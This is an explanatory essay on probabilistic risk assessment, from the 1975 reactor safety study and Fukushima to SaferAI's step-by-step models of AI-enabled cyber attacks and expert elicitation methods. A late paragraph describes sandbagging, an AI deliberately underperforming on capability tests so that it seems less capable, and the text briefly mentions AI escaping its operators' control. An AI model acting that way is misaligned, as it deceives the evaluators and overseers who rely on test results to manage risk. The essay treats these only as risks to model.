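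A few hundred reactor-years provided too little data even for most individual parts, so the team used failure rates from fossil-fuel power stations and chemical plants. Specialists raised the rates for equipment that would have to work in hot steam or radiation. Most of the resulting ranges spanned a factor of 10 or 100. A computer repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and recorded how much the final estimate varied.

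### When one cause defeats two safety systems

Multiplying failure probabilities gives the wrong answer when failures are linked. Suppose a pipe at a plant breaks once in 1,000 years, and either of two cooling systems can then prevent a meltdown. Each system fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both systems fail 1 time in 10,000, and the plant has a meltdown once in 10 million years.

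If a tenth of each system's failures instead come from a shared power supply that disables both at once, the chance that both fail rises by a factor of eleven. Each system on its own is still as reliable as before.

| After the pipe breaks | Independent failures | With a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Both systems work | 98.01% | 98.11% |
| Only the first fails | 0.99% | 0.89% |
| Only the second fails | 0.99% | 0.89% |
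| Both fail and the core melts | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| Average time between meltdowns | 10 million years | About 925,000 years |

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It also limits how much adding backups helps. A third cooling system of the same kind would cut the first estimate by a factor of 100, but it would cut the second by only 7% if it relied on the same power supply as the other two.

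Rasmussen's team found that one failure could make another more likely in a real plant. After a shutdown the fuel still produces heat, and a backup system pumps in water to carry it away. This system failed about 4 times in 100,000 when the grid was working and 15 times in 100,000 when it was not, largely because its electric pumps then depended on diesel generators, one of which served two reactors. The team expected a plant to lose grid power 0.2 times a year and judged that 20% of these losses would last more than about an hour. Multiplying 0.2 by 0.00015 by 0.2 gives a 6 in a million chance per year that the backup system fails during an outage that long. Using the failure rate for a working grid would have given 1.6 in a million.

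### One meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years

The study put the chance of a core melt at 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor per year, or about 1 in 20,000, with an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1 in 3,300. The central estimate was fifty times the figure from the 1957 poll. The increase came from small leaks and from routine shutdowns followed by equipment failures, both of which contributed more than large pipe breaks.

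On the UK register's scale, the rating for this estimate would depend on how many reactors the assessor chose to consider. A single reactor would have a 0.025% chance of a meltdown over five years, which is "very low", while a fleet of 100 would have a chance of about 2.5%, which is "medium".

The team expected most meltdowns to kill nobody, because the containment building would hold back most of the radioactive material or the molten fuel would sink into the ground. It estimated a one-in-a-million chance per year that an accident at any of 100 plants would kill 1,000 or more people. The executive summary stated that a meteorite was equally likely to kill that many Americans, and critics objected that the summary made reactors look safer than the evidence allowed.

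### The Lewis review

In 1977 the NRC asked a group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis to examine the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) approved of event trees and fault trees and wanted the regulator to use them more. They could not tell whether the estimate for core melt was too high or too low, but they were sure that its error range, a factor of five, was too narrow. They did not offer a figure of their own.

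Lewis and colleagues' sharpest criticism concerned failures with a common cause. Operators insert control rods to stop a reactor quickly, and the team had estimated the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. One rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail once in a trillion attempts. As the opposite extreme, the team assumed that all three fail in 1% of the cases where one does, which gives one in a million. It then took the geometric mean of the two figures, one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". They considered the lower figure absurd and saw no reason to place the true value halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale. An ordinary average of the two is about 5 in 10 million, 500 times the team's estimate.

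A later analysis by NRC staff used operating experience instead. Across 659 reactor-years, operators at one plant, an American-designed reactor in Germany, had found the whole shutdown system out of action during a test. Given how often a reactor needs the system and how long such a fault would go unnoticed, this implied a failure rate four to five times the study's estimate.

The reviewers also objected that the team had analysed only two reactors in detail and then applied the results to 100. One of those two had an automatic pump switch that cut the calculated risk from one type of accident by a factor of ten, and many other reactors lacked it.

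The reviewers accepted that no list of accident sequences can be mathematically complete, and asked whether the missing sequences were likely to add little to the risk. They were not convinced of this for fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people. In March 1975, just as the team was finishing the study, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged many safety cables. Rasmussen's group, which had judged large fires to be a minor risk, then made a quick calculation from this one fire. It put the chance of a meltdown caused by fire at about 20% of the chance from all other causes. Lewis and colleagues also doubted this calculation, partly because it inferred how repair times vary from a single observed time.

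One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, went further than the rest and doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that the risk was well below the limit set by experience. Lewis himself replied "That's exactly right" when the interviewer in *Nuclear Reactors*, a television broadcast of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, asked him whether the findings might be right but impossible to verify.

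The industry defended the study's estimate but not its precision. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's average figures were probably 12 times too high and could not be too low by a factor of four or more. It also found the error bars too small by a factor of 13. Critics and defenders therefore disagreed about whether the figures were too high or too low, but both thought the study understated its uncertainty.

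The Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded by withdrawing its endorsement of the executive summary. It accepted that the peer review had been inadequate and that people should not use the absolute risk figures uncritically. The reviewers had complained that the study's staff sometimes ignored or evaded sound objections, and that outsiders struggled to trace a calculation through the report.

### Three Mile Island

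About two months after that statement, in March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and nobody died from the immediate effects.

The accident was unlikely under the study's estimate. American commercial reactors had by then run for roughly 400 reactor-years, and the study's central figure implied a 2% chance of at least one meltdown in that time. Its upper bound implied an 11% chance. A single early accident cannot refute such an estimate, but it gave people who already thought the estimate was too low a good reason to keep doubting it.

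The accident at Three Mile Island did more good than harm to the reputation of probabilistic methods. Rasmussen's team had identified small losses of coolant, interrupted operation and human error as major sources of risk, and all three contributed to the accident. Six months before it, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and rules still gave these risks too little attention. Two official investigations, one for the president and one for the NRC, later recommended wider use of probabilistic methods. The analysts had been better at finding the weak points than at calculating how often they would cause a meltdown.

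This kind of analysis had already proved useful. In one of the two reactors, two valves in a row kept high-pressure water out of pipes that could not withstand it. If one valve failed open, nobody would notice, and the plant might run for years with only the other for protection. The team estimated a 4 in a million chance per year that both would fail, and calculated that monthly tests would make this about 20 times less likely. By the time of the Lewis review, the affected plants had dealt with the problem without needing an accurate figure for the total risk.

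### Expert judgment in NUREG-1150

Rasmussen's team had used personal judgment in many places without always labelling it. Lewis and colleagues considered such judgment unavoidable and defended it by comparison with horse racing, where the final odds match the results well over the long run. They wanted analysts to say which numbers were judgments, and to take extra care where nobody had any experience, as with the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel.

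The NRC made judgment a formal part of the calculation in its next large study, NUREG-1150, which covered five plants and appeared in final form in 1990. The NRC convened panels of specialists for questions on which computer models and experiments gave conflicting answers, such as whether molten fuel would break through a containment building. The specialists received training in expressing uncertainty as probabilities, then studied the evidence and discussed it. Each then gave a separate probability distribution, with reasons. The analysts averaged these distributions, weighting every expert equally rather than favouring those who had done best on test questions.

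Critics faulted an early draft in 1987 for how it chose and used its experts, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised the procedure. In June 1989 the commission also set up a special committee of American and foreign specialists to review the work before it influenced policy, which had not been done for the first study.

NUREG-1150 re-examined the two plants that Rasmussen's team had used, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. For accidents that start inside the plant, the average estimate was about 4 × 10⁻⁵ per year at Surry and 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ at Peach Bottom. In 1975, Rasmussen's team had estimated 6 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁵. For earthquakes, the analysts used two sets of expert opinion on how often strong shaking occurs, one from a national laboratory and one from the industry. The results differed so much that the analysts reported them separately, and formal elicitation could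 not settle which group was right.

### Prediction and experience

The world's commercial power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. At a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ meltdowns per reactor-year, one meltdown would be expected in that time. At least three accidents have melted a core: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, where three reactors melted down. The observed rate depends on how these are counted.

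| What counts | Number | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year | Compared with the 1975 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents worldwide, with Fukushima as one | 3 | 20,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 times |
| Melted cores worldwide | 5 | 20,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 times |
| The same, plus partial melting at Fermi 1 and twice at Saint-Laurent | 8 | 20,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 8 times |
| United States, Three Mile Island only | 1 | About 5,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 times |

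Most of these rates are above the central estimate and below the upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴. If the true rate were 5 × 10⁻⁵, the chance of three or more accidents in 20,000 reactor-years would be 8%. Counting the five melted cores as independent events would lower that chance to 0.4%, but one tsunami caused three of them. The estimate seems to have been too low by a small factor, and the data fit badly with the industry's view that it was 12 times too high.

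People have argued since the 1970s about whether such comparisons are fair, partly because they disagree about which reactors to count. Rasmussen's team included military reactors in its record to argue that its estimate was reasonable, but Lewis and colleagues called the relevance of naval experience questionable. Rasmussen's study covered only American water-cooled reactors, so a strict test of it would leave out Chernobyl, a Soviet design with a graphite core and no Western-style containment building. It would also leave out Fermi 1, near Detroit, which was cooled by liquid sodium, and the French reactors at Saint-Laurent, which were cooled by gas. Fukushima is harder to exclude because its reactors were an American design.

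People also disagree about whether reactors have become safer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned readers of its study not to multiply its figure by the 1,000 reactors that some people then expected by 2000, because cars and aircraft had become safer with experience and reactors probably would too. If so, an average over sixty years overstates the present risk. Operators made many changes after each accident, but the record is too short to measure their effect. There has been no meltdown in the roughly 6,500 reactor-years since Fukushima. Even if accidents still happened at the long-run rate of three per 20,000 reactor-years, there would be a 38% chance of going that long without one.

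The definition of an accident is also open to dispute. At Three Mile Island, the core melted inside an intact containment building, which was a financial disaster for the plant's owner. Chernobyl and Fukushima contaminated the surrounding regions and were disasters for everyone nearby. The table omits near misses, which the NRC later began to score by how close they came to core damage.

### The height of the wave at Fukushima

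The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid, and its diesel generators started as they should. A tsunami about 14 metres high arrived less than an hour later. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, had designed its defences for a wave of 5.7 metres. Water flooded generators, switchgear and batteries together, and three reactors lost power for cooling.

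An event tree for the Fukushima accident would look ordinary. The 1975 study listed loss of power among the leading causes of meltdown and noted that nearly everything else depends on power. It also assumed that in about half of the long power failures at one plant, electricity would return within one to three hours. At Fukushima it took days. The main error was in the tree's first number, the frequency of a wave high enough to flood the site. If such a wave comes once in 1,000 years and always disables the power supply, the risk of a meltdown is at least 1 in 1,000 per year, however reliable the pumps and valves are. That is 20 times the study's estimate for all causes combined.

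Rasmussen's team covered waves in a few lines, treating the remaining risk as negligible because designers had to allow for the largest waves that "can be expected". This reasoning depends on the expectation being right. In 2008 the Tokyo company calculated that an earthquake off the coast could produce a wave of up to 15.7 metres at the site, but it had not built stronger defences by 2011.

Fukushima was also a common-cause failure, on a larger scale than the trees usually covered. Engineers estimated the risk for one reactor at a time. If each reactor has a 5 × 10⁻⁵ chance of a meltdown per year, the chance of three independent meltdowns in the same year is about one in eight trillion.

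### What the method needed

The trees worked well partly because a reactor is made of known parts that obey known physics. Engineers could rule out most of the 130,000 sequences because they understood what each system did and what it depended on. Rasmussen's team noted that this might not carry over to other technologies. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AI. The classical method assumes that analysts can identify in advance how a system might fail, which is hard for general-purpose systems, and several groups are trying to adapt it.

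Engineers also had a history of failures for individual parts, such as pumps that didn't start, even though no core had melted in an American commercial plant. Where that history was missing, as with sabotage, the team gave no probability. Plants change slowly, so a failure rate measured over ten years still describes much the same equipment in the next ten. Even so, each plant needed its own analysis, because a different switch or a shared generator could change the estimate severalfold between plants with similar reactors.

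Accident estimates stayed useful only if someone kept revising them. In 1988 the NRC asked the owner of every American plant to search it for weak points, and after Fukushima it ordered owners to reassess the flood and earthquake hazards to their plants. Owners of the newest plants must update their risk assessments regularly. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a campaign group, has criticised the regulator for requiring these calculations without setting minimum standards for them. It also objects that they cover damage to the core but not the used fuel in storage pools.

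American regulators never relied on probabilities alone. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says it combines calculated risks with engineering judgment, and plants must meet fixed design requirements whatever their calculated risk. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found the same combination in all five industries they examined, which included nuclear power, aviation and finance.

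The flood rules of the 1970s show how a fixed requirement can provide a safety margin that does not depend on estimating how often a flood will occur. For the Monticello plant on the upper Mississippi, engineers combined the heaviest snowpack in a century with the fastest plausible thaw and the largest plausible rainstorm. The plant had to survive the resulting flood, which was almost eight times the largest on record. Fukushima also had a fixed requirement, but its designers set it too low.

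The study handled sabotage in a similar way. The team knew of no comprehensive method for estimating how often someone would attack a plant, so it looked at how well the plant's guards, barriers and design would protect against an attack.

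## Can an AI catastrophe be estimated step by step?

Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, have tried to estimate how often people will succeed in causing harm by misusing AI. Rasmussen's team did not attempt a similar estimate for sabotage. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that borrows from fault and event trees. The method traces a harm from its first cause to the resulting damage and puts a number on each step. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyber attack.

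### From a scenario to an annual loss

The analysts start by choosing scenarios. A cyber attack has an attacker, a target and a method, and combining published lists of each gives 560 possibilities, of which SaferAI kept nine. It favoured attacks that have been common in the past, dropped implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking a power station, and kept those where it expected AI to make a difference.

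For each scenario, the analysts then estimate the yearly damage as if attackers had no useful help from AI. They multiply four factors:

annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

If 100 groups each made 20 attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeeded and each success cost $500,000, the expected loss would be $10 million a year. AI could raise any of the four factors. If it doubled all of them, the loss would rise sixteenfold, to $160 million.

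The baseline figures come from incident reports, government statistics and security companies, and a specialist reviews each model. To test the review, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent one reviewer, who objected to all three.

The chance of success is the most complicated factor, so the analysts split it into steps. They take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network or moving around inside it. They count a tactic as a step only if failing at it would stop the attack, so an attacker has to succeed at every step and the analysts can multiply the probabilities. Some tactics can be carried out in more than one way. If an attacker can try two independent ways into a network, with chances of 0.3 and 0.2, the probability of getting in is 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.44.

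The next step is to estimate how AI changes each factor. Direct measurements are scarce, so SaferAI uses scores on two sets of hacking tests, Cybench (40 competition puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws). It ranks the tasks by difficulty and asks experts what each factor would be if a given task were the hardest the attackers' AI could solve. With answers for about five tasks, the analysts can draw a curve relating test scores to risk and reuse it when a better AI model appears.

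Each expert gives a best guess and a range for each factor. To combine the ranges, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, calculates the loss, and repeats this many times. The results give an average annual loss and show how unsure the experts are about it.

### What the cyber models found

Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with a world in which attackers had unrestricted access to the best AI of October 2025. They took this to mean AI that could solve 55% of Cybench tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks. The estimated risk rose in seven scenarios and fell in two.

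| Attacker | Attack | Estimated risk with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Phishing to redirect a company's payments | Higher (largest rise) |
| Small criminal group | Data theft using bought passwords | Higher |
| Small criminal group | Stealing login details to sell | Higher |
| Organised criminals | Flooding a service with traffic | Higher |
| Organised criminals | Ransomware against a small company | Higher |
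| Organised criminals | Ransomware against a large company | Lower |
| State-level group | Sabotage of a small infrastructure site | Higher |
| State-level group | Sabotage of a large infrastructure site | Higher |
| Leading state agency | Espionage | Lower |

The two falls probably reflect how SaferAI obtained its estimates. Nine human specialists worked on one scenario, ransomware against a small company. For the other eight, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five specialists. Its answers included the suggestion that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Its ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which cut off the highest values and lowered the average. In the ransomware scenario, which the model also estimated, the humans expected a much larger rise in risk, in places more than ten times as large.

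AI raised the risk in different ways across scenarios. The chance of success went up in seven of the nine scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the main reason the risk changed. AI also did not consistently help amateurs more than professionals.

The team also estimated the risk from an AI that could solve every task in both tests, and the totals were much higher than for the AI of 2025. For sabotage of a large site, the simulated experts' estimates implied that 2025 AI gave little help with the hardest technical step, but that an AI with perfect scores would probably complete it. These higher estimates are probably more relevant now, because at the rate the AI Security Institute measured, the length of the cyber tasks that leading models can complete would have grown about sevenfold between October 2025 and December 2026.

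Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact figures for decisions. An average loss is also hard to use for rating a catastrophe, because it doesn't show how likely the worst outcomes are. An expected loss of $1 billion a year could mean $1 billion of damage every year, or a 1% chance each year of a $100 billion disaster, which would reach level 5 on the AI severity scale. SaferAI asked its experts how unsure they were about the average, but not how bad an extreme year could be, and it recommends modelling extreme losses separately.

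All nine scenarios also have historical precedents. When an attack is entirely new, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying zero by any effect of AI still gives zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking a uranium processing plant. An analyst would have to invent the number of attackers and attempts rather than estimate how much AI increases them. SaferAI believes its method could extend to biological weapons and loss of control, but has tested it in depth only on cyber attacks.

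### Four guesses multiplied together

A simple example shows how sensitive this kind of calculation is. Suppose that people or AI systems start down a dangerous path 40 times a year, and that a catastrophe follows only if four steps all happen, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02. Multiplying these gives 0.00002 per attempt, or 0.0008 catastrophes a year, or one every 1,250 years. The chance of at least one in five years is 1 − e^(−0.004), or 0.4%, which is "low" on the UK register's scale.

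Each of the four probabilities could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Rasmussen's team allowed for errors that large in many ordinary reactor parts. The table shows what happens if some of the steps are three times more likely than the analyst thought.

| Steps estimated three times too low | Catastrophes per year | Chance over five years | UK band |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0008 | 0.4% | Low |
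| One | 0.0024 | 1.2% | Medium |
| Two | 0.0072 | 3.5% | Medium |
| Three | 0.0216 | 10% | High |
| All four | 0.0648 | 28% | Very high |

If all four probabilities are three times too high instead, the five-year chance is 0.005%, or "very low". The same model can therefore produce any rating on the scale. For deliberate attacks, which the register rates over two years, the ratings range from "very low" to "high".

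Errors in different steps might cancel out, depending on where they come from. Suppose the true value of each probability is equally likely to be three times the estimate or a third of it. If the four errors are independent, there is only a 1 in 16 chance that every estimate is too low, and averaging over all the possibilities gives a five-year chance of 2.8%. But a single mistaken belief, such as a misjudgment of how capable the AI is, could push all four estimates the same way, and the average would then be 14%.

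Both averages are far above the 0.4% that came from multiplying the best guesses, because the few cases in which everything is likelier than expected raise the average. This is a good reason to run a simulation instead of a single multiplication. SaferAI draws all the values from one expert at a time, which preserves any consistent optimism or pessimism in that expert's answers but can't correct a mistake that all the experts share.

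### Steps that depend on one another

Multiplying the probabilities of linked steps can underestimate the risk, as it can with linked failures in a reactor, even if every probability is right on average. Suppose that in the four-step example a tenth of the attempts come from skilled groups, who pass each step four times as often as the average, with probabilities of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.08. Everyone else passes each step at two-thirds of the average rate, so the overall averages are still 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02. The five-year chance of a catastrophe rises from 0.4% to 9.8%, and nearly all of it comes from the skilled groups.

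The analyst mistakenly used the average for everyone at every step. Someone who has passed the first step has a 40% chance of being skilled, up from 10%, so their chance of passing the second step is 20%, twice the average.

SaferAI deals with this by asking experts for the probability of each step given that the attacker has already passed the one before. It also fixes the type of attacker in each scenario, which reduces the variation in skill, and ties the steps to the same few test scores. The method still leaves out some links. For example, more people would probably try an attack if it became easier, but Murray and colleagues do not connect the number of attackers to the chance of success.

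A Bayesian network can represent such links directly. It is a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain, such as an attacker's skill, and arrows run from each node to the nodes it influences. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its possible states, given the states of the nodes that point to it. SaferAI uses a simple network of this type to combine its estimates. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes more detailed networks, with nodes for the abilities of AI models, the behaviour of attackers and the strength of defences. The final node could give the probability that the overall risk is low, medium, high or intolerable.

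In the example above, the analyst would add a node for the attacker's skill, with arrows to all four steps. If the analyst then entered that an attacker had passed the first step, the network would raise the probability that the attacker is skilled to 40% and update the later steps. Analysts can also run the network backwards by assuming that the risk has become intolerable and seeing which causes become more likely.

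In a September 2026 paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues compare the two approaches. SaferAI's models trace particular attacks in detail and give the result in money. The richer networks model how parts of the wider system interact, including the balance between attack and defence, and give the probability of crossing a regulator's limit.

The richer networks need far more numbers. A model with five factors has ten pairs that might be linked, and one with ten factors has 45. The probability tables grow even faster. A node with five arrows pointing to it, each from a node with four states, needs a separate set of probabilities for each of 1,024 combinations. Experts would have to supply most of these probabilities, since the data do not exist. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models treat their factors as independent, which is rarely justified.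 An AI that is good at writing malware, for instance, is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. But they warn that adding the links can introduce so much new uncertainty that it is not worth doing.

### Scenarios that nobody has listed

Neither approach can account for routes to disaster that the analyst has left out. Bayesian networks often include a "leak", the probability that the outcome happens in some way not shown in the diagram. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, though they accept that they have not found every route. In the four-step example, if unlisted routes caused one catastrophe every 500 years, the five-year chance would rise from 0.4% to 1.4% and the rating from "low" to "medium".

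SaferAI's way of choosing scenarios widens this gap for unprecedented events because it favours attacks that have been common. Experts told the team that AI might bring entirely new combinations, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with a self-spreading program. Murray and colleagues reply that such attacks are probably a small part of the risk over the next twelve months. That seems reasonable for ordinary cybercrime, but less so for a five-year rating meant to include catastrophes.

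*Dark Speculation* proposes a way to lengthen the list. It sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. An agency would write a detailed story about a possible AI catastrophe and send it to underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers. Working separately from the writers, they would estimate how often the event might happen and how much damage it would do. The agency would add the answer to its estimate for events that have already happened, publish the total and begin another story. In the paper's notation, the expected annual loss from sudden catastrophes is

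λ_O ξ_O + λ_I ξ_I,

where λ is how often an event happens, ξ is its average cost, and the letters O and I stand for observed and imagined events. An imagined catastrophe that would happen once in 200 years and cost $50 billion adds $250 million a year. An analyst who counts only past events would leave this out, unless the danger occurred to them anyway. If there is a 30% chance of that, the analyst's estimate is too low by $175 million a year on average.

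This shows that an analyst who imagines more events will count more of the risk, but not that the total is close to the truth. The underwriters would be guessing the cost of events that have never happened, with nothing to correct their guesses. The paper's model allows for such errors but assumes that they average out to zero, which would be false if the underwriters shared a bias. The total also omits events that nobody has imagined. The paper notes that people who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate the risk that remains.

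### Insurers and hypothetical terrorist attacks

US insurers already do part of this work. *Dark Speculation* describes a federal terrorism insurance programme that requires them to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. The programme's 2024 scenario was a car bomb spreading radioactive material over Atlanta, and it specified the street corner, time of day and wind direction. Insurers had to estimate the cost of damaged property, interrupted business and medical care for workers in the area.

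The Atlanta exercise is a good precedent for estimating severity, since an insurer knows which buildings and workers it covers and can add up the likely claims. It is a weaker precedent for estimating likelihood, because insurers in the programme mainly had to estimate losses. The proposal for AI would also need underwriters to estimate how often each catastrophe will happen, and the exercise provides no evidence that they can. Losses would also be harder to estimate for some AI scenarios, because a bomb has a location and a radius, while nobody knows what a system that escaped its operators' control would damage.

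### Attackers who adapt

Unlike a faulty pump, an attacker may respond to a fix by looking for another way in. Suppose the best route into a network works 5% of the time and the second-best works 4%. Closing the best route cuts the risk by only a fifth, because attackers switch to the other. A model that includes only the best route would show the risk falling to zero. Murray and colleagues simplify their models by following a single path for each scenario. They also point out that attackers' habits change quickly. The ransomware group Cl0p, for example, used to both steal and encrypt its victims' files, but now often only steals them.

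SaferAI's models leave out most of what defenders might do in response to AI. Murray and colleagues justify this by arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI sooner. The models also assume that attackers can get past the safeguards on AI systems, because even the best ones could be broken when the team did its work. Both choices make the estimates too high if defences or safeguards improve, while missing scenarios make them too low. Participants in the 2026 workshop suggested that many current methods give a lower bound on the risk, because they cover only some of the scenarios. That may be true of the total risk, but the estimate for any one scenario could still be too high.

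Standard Bayesian networks cannot easily represent this back-and-forth because their arrows cannot form a loop. An attack can influence a defence, but the defence cannot then influence the next attack unless the analyst adds a separate set of nodes for each period. Jackson and colleagues think this is feasible but would require many more numbers. The alternative is to keep the model simple and update it often, though they doubt that the field has enough people and money to do so.

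If the danger is loss of control, the AI system itself may adapt. Developers judge an AI's abilities by testing it, so a system that performed badly on purpose, which researchers call "sandbagging", would seem less capable than it is. Careless testing would have the same effect. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would matter more than any other factor if their models included it, because it would make the estimates too low in every scenario at once. In the four-step example, it could make all four probabilities three times too low.

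### Test scores in place of failure rates

A language model has no parts, such as pumps or valves, whose failures engineers can count, so SaferAI relies on test scores instead. Jackson and colleagues consider these scores useful for showing that a model has an ability, but not for showing how often people will use it or what will result. Experts have to use their judgement to estimate both.

A test may also be a poor match for the step it is used to estimate. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench measures how well an AI can deceive people, so SaferAI has to infer this from hacking scores. Amateur phishing, the scenario with the largest estimated rise, depends heavily on deception.

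Splitting the problem into smaller parts doesn't always help. An expert may have a good idea of how often a government's hackers get into a network without knowing how they do it. Asking about each method separately requires a list of methods, and some will be missing. Experts may also picture different attacks when they answer, and then their combined estimate doesn't describe any attack that could really happen. With extra steps, an analyst can count the same obstacle twice. If the analyst added a fifth step with a probability of 0.5 to the example, but the fourth step already included that difficulty, the estimated risk would be half what it should be.

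### Checking the steps instead of the total

There is no record of AI catastrophes to check the totals from these models against, as there is for floods. In the four-step example, the high estimate is 81 times the low one, but under either estimate most years would pass without a catastrophe. By the rule of three, it would take about 46 years without a catastrophe to rule out the high estimate.

Defenders of the method reply that the steps can be checked much sooner. Of the 40 attempts each year, eight should pass the first step if the original estimates are right, and 24 should if every step is three times as likely.

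| Step | Attempts per year that pass it, original estimates | If every step is three times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 24 |
| Second | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| Third | 0.04 | 1.1 |
| Fourth (catastrophe) | 0.0008 | 0.065 |

One year of good records would settle the first step, and a few years would show a lot about the second and third. But the fourth step's probability of 0.02 would remain a guess, because under the original estimates an attempt gets that far only once in 25 years. Good records are also hard to get. Murray and colleagues found little public information about failed attacks, because attackers do not report them and victims often hide them or never notice them.

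Experiments can fill some of the gaps. In an "uplift study", researchers compare how well one group performs a task with an AI model and another performs it without one. Murray and colleagues plan to publish predictions for such studies before the results are known, so that others can check their risk models. They add that some of the effects they predict are large enough for security companies to notice. One risk model predicts a substantial rise in the number of ransomware attacks per group once AI can solve all of BountyBench. If no such rise appeared, something in the model would be wrong.

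The other part of the defence is that the assumptions are visible. A reader who disagrees with the 0.05 in the third step can say why, put in another number and see how much the answer changes. If the reader had only a rating of "low", there would be no separate assumptions to dispute. Jackson and colleagues recommend listing every assumption with the evidence for it, and revising the model when an assumption fails or a much more capable AI appears.

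An explicit assumption can still be wrong, but some decisions don't require an accurate total. Two models' estimates of annual damage might differ by a factor of ten, even though in both models stronger passwords prevent more damage than faster software updates. Jackson and colleagues consider that kind of agreement useful evidence for choosing between safeguards. Choosing a band on a likelihood scale is harder because the band depends on the total.

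## What are expert probabilities worth?

An assessor who needs an overall probability can ask experts for one directly instead of estimating each step. Two recent panels gave estimates for AI that differ by a factor of about 70. Saeri and colleagues questioned 272 experts in late 2025, who gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites another panel, which gave an AI-related catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. On the UK register's five-year scale, 21.5% is "high" and 0.3% is "low".

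### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's method

A probability estimate from a group of experts depends partly on how the question is asked, who else is listening, and how the answers are combined. Structured procedures are designed to control these influences. Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published estimates of existential hazards and recommended that researchers use such procedures more, especially the Delphi method. They also found that people in the field often cite estimates from badly executed studies when better ones exist.

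In a Delphi study, experts answer separately and anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and after each of the first two they sent out the written comments and charts of the ratings. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. Repeating the questions removes disagreements that arose only because experts read a definition differently. Neither helps if most of the panel makes the same mistake, and some experts may drift towards the average just because they have seen it.

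In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts study the question, give a private first estimate, and discuss the anonymised results with a facilitator. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages these, so the experts don't have to agree. The protocol also tries to reduce overconfidence by asking for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best guess, and then for the expert's confidence that the range contains the true value. Suppose an expert expects 10 attacks, gives a range of 5 to 20, and is 50% confident in it. To compare this with other answers at 80% confidence, the analyst multiplies the distances from the best guess by 80/50, which widens the range to 2 to 26.

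Both procedures usually count every expert equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that weights experts by how well they answer test questions to which the analyst knows the answers. For each question, the expert gives three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These values create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. If *p*ᵢ are these expected shares and *s*ᵢ are the actual shares over *N* questions, the calibration score is

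P(χ²₃ ≥ 2*N* Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)),

where χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

Suppose Anna and Ben each answer ten questions with a median and a range. Nine of the true answers fall within Anna's ranges, five below her medians and four above, and the tenth falls above her range. Her calibration score is 0.68. Only four fall within Ben's ranges, two on each side of his medians, while three fall below his ranges and three above. He scores 0.002. Cooke multiplies this score by another that rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can capture the true answer by giving an enormous range. Experts whose calibration score is below a set minimum get no weight, however eminent they are.

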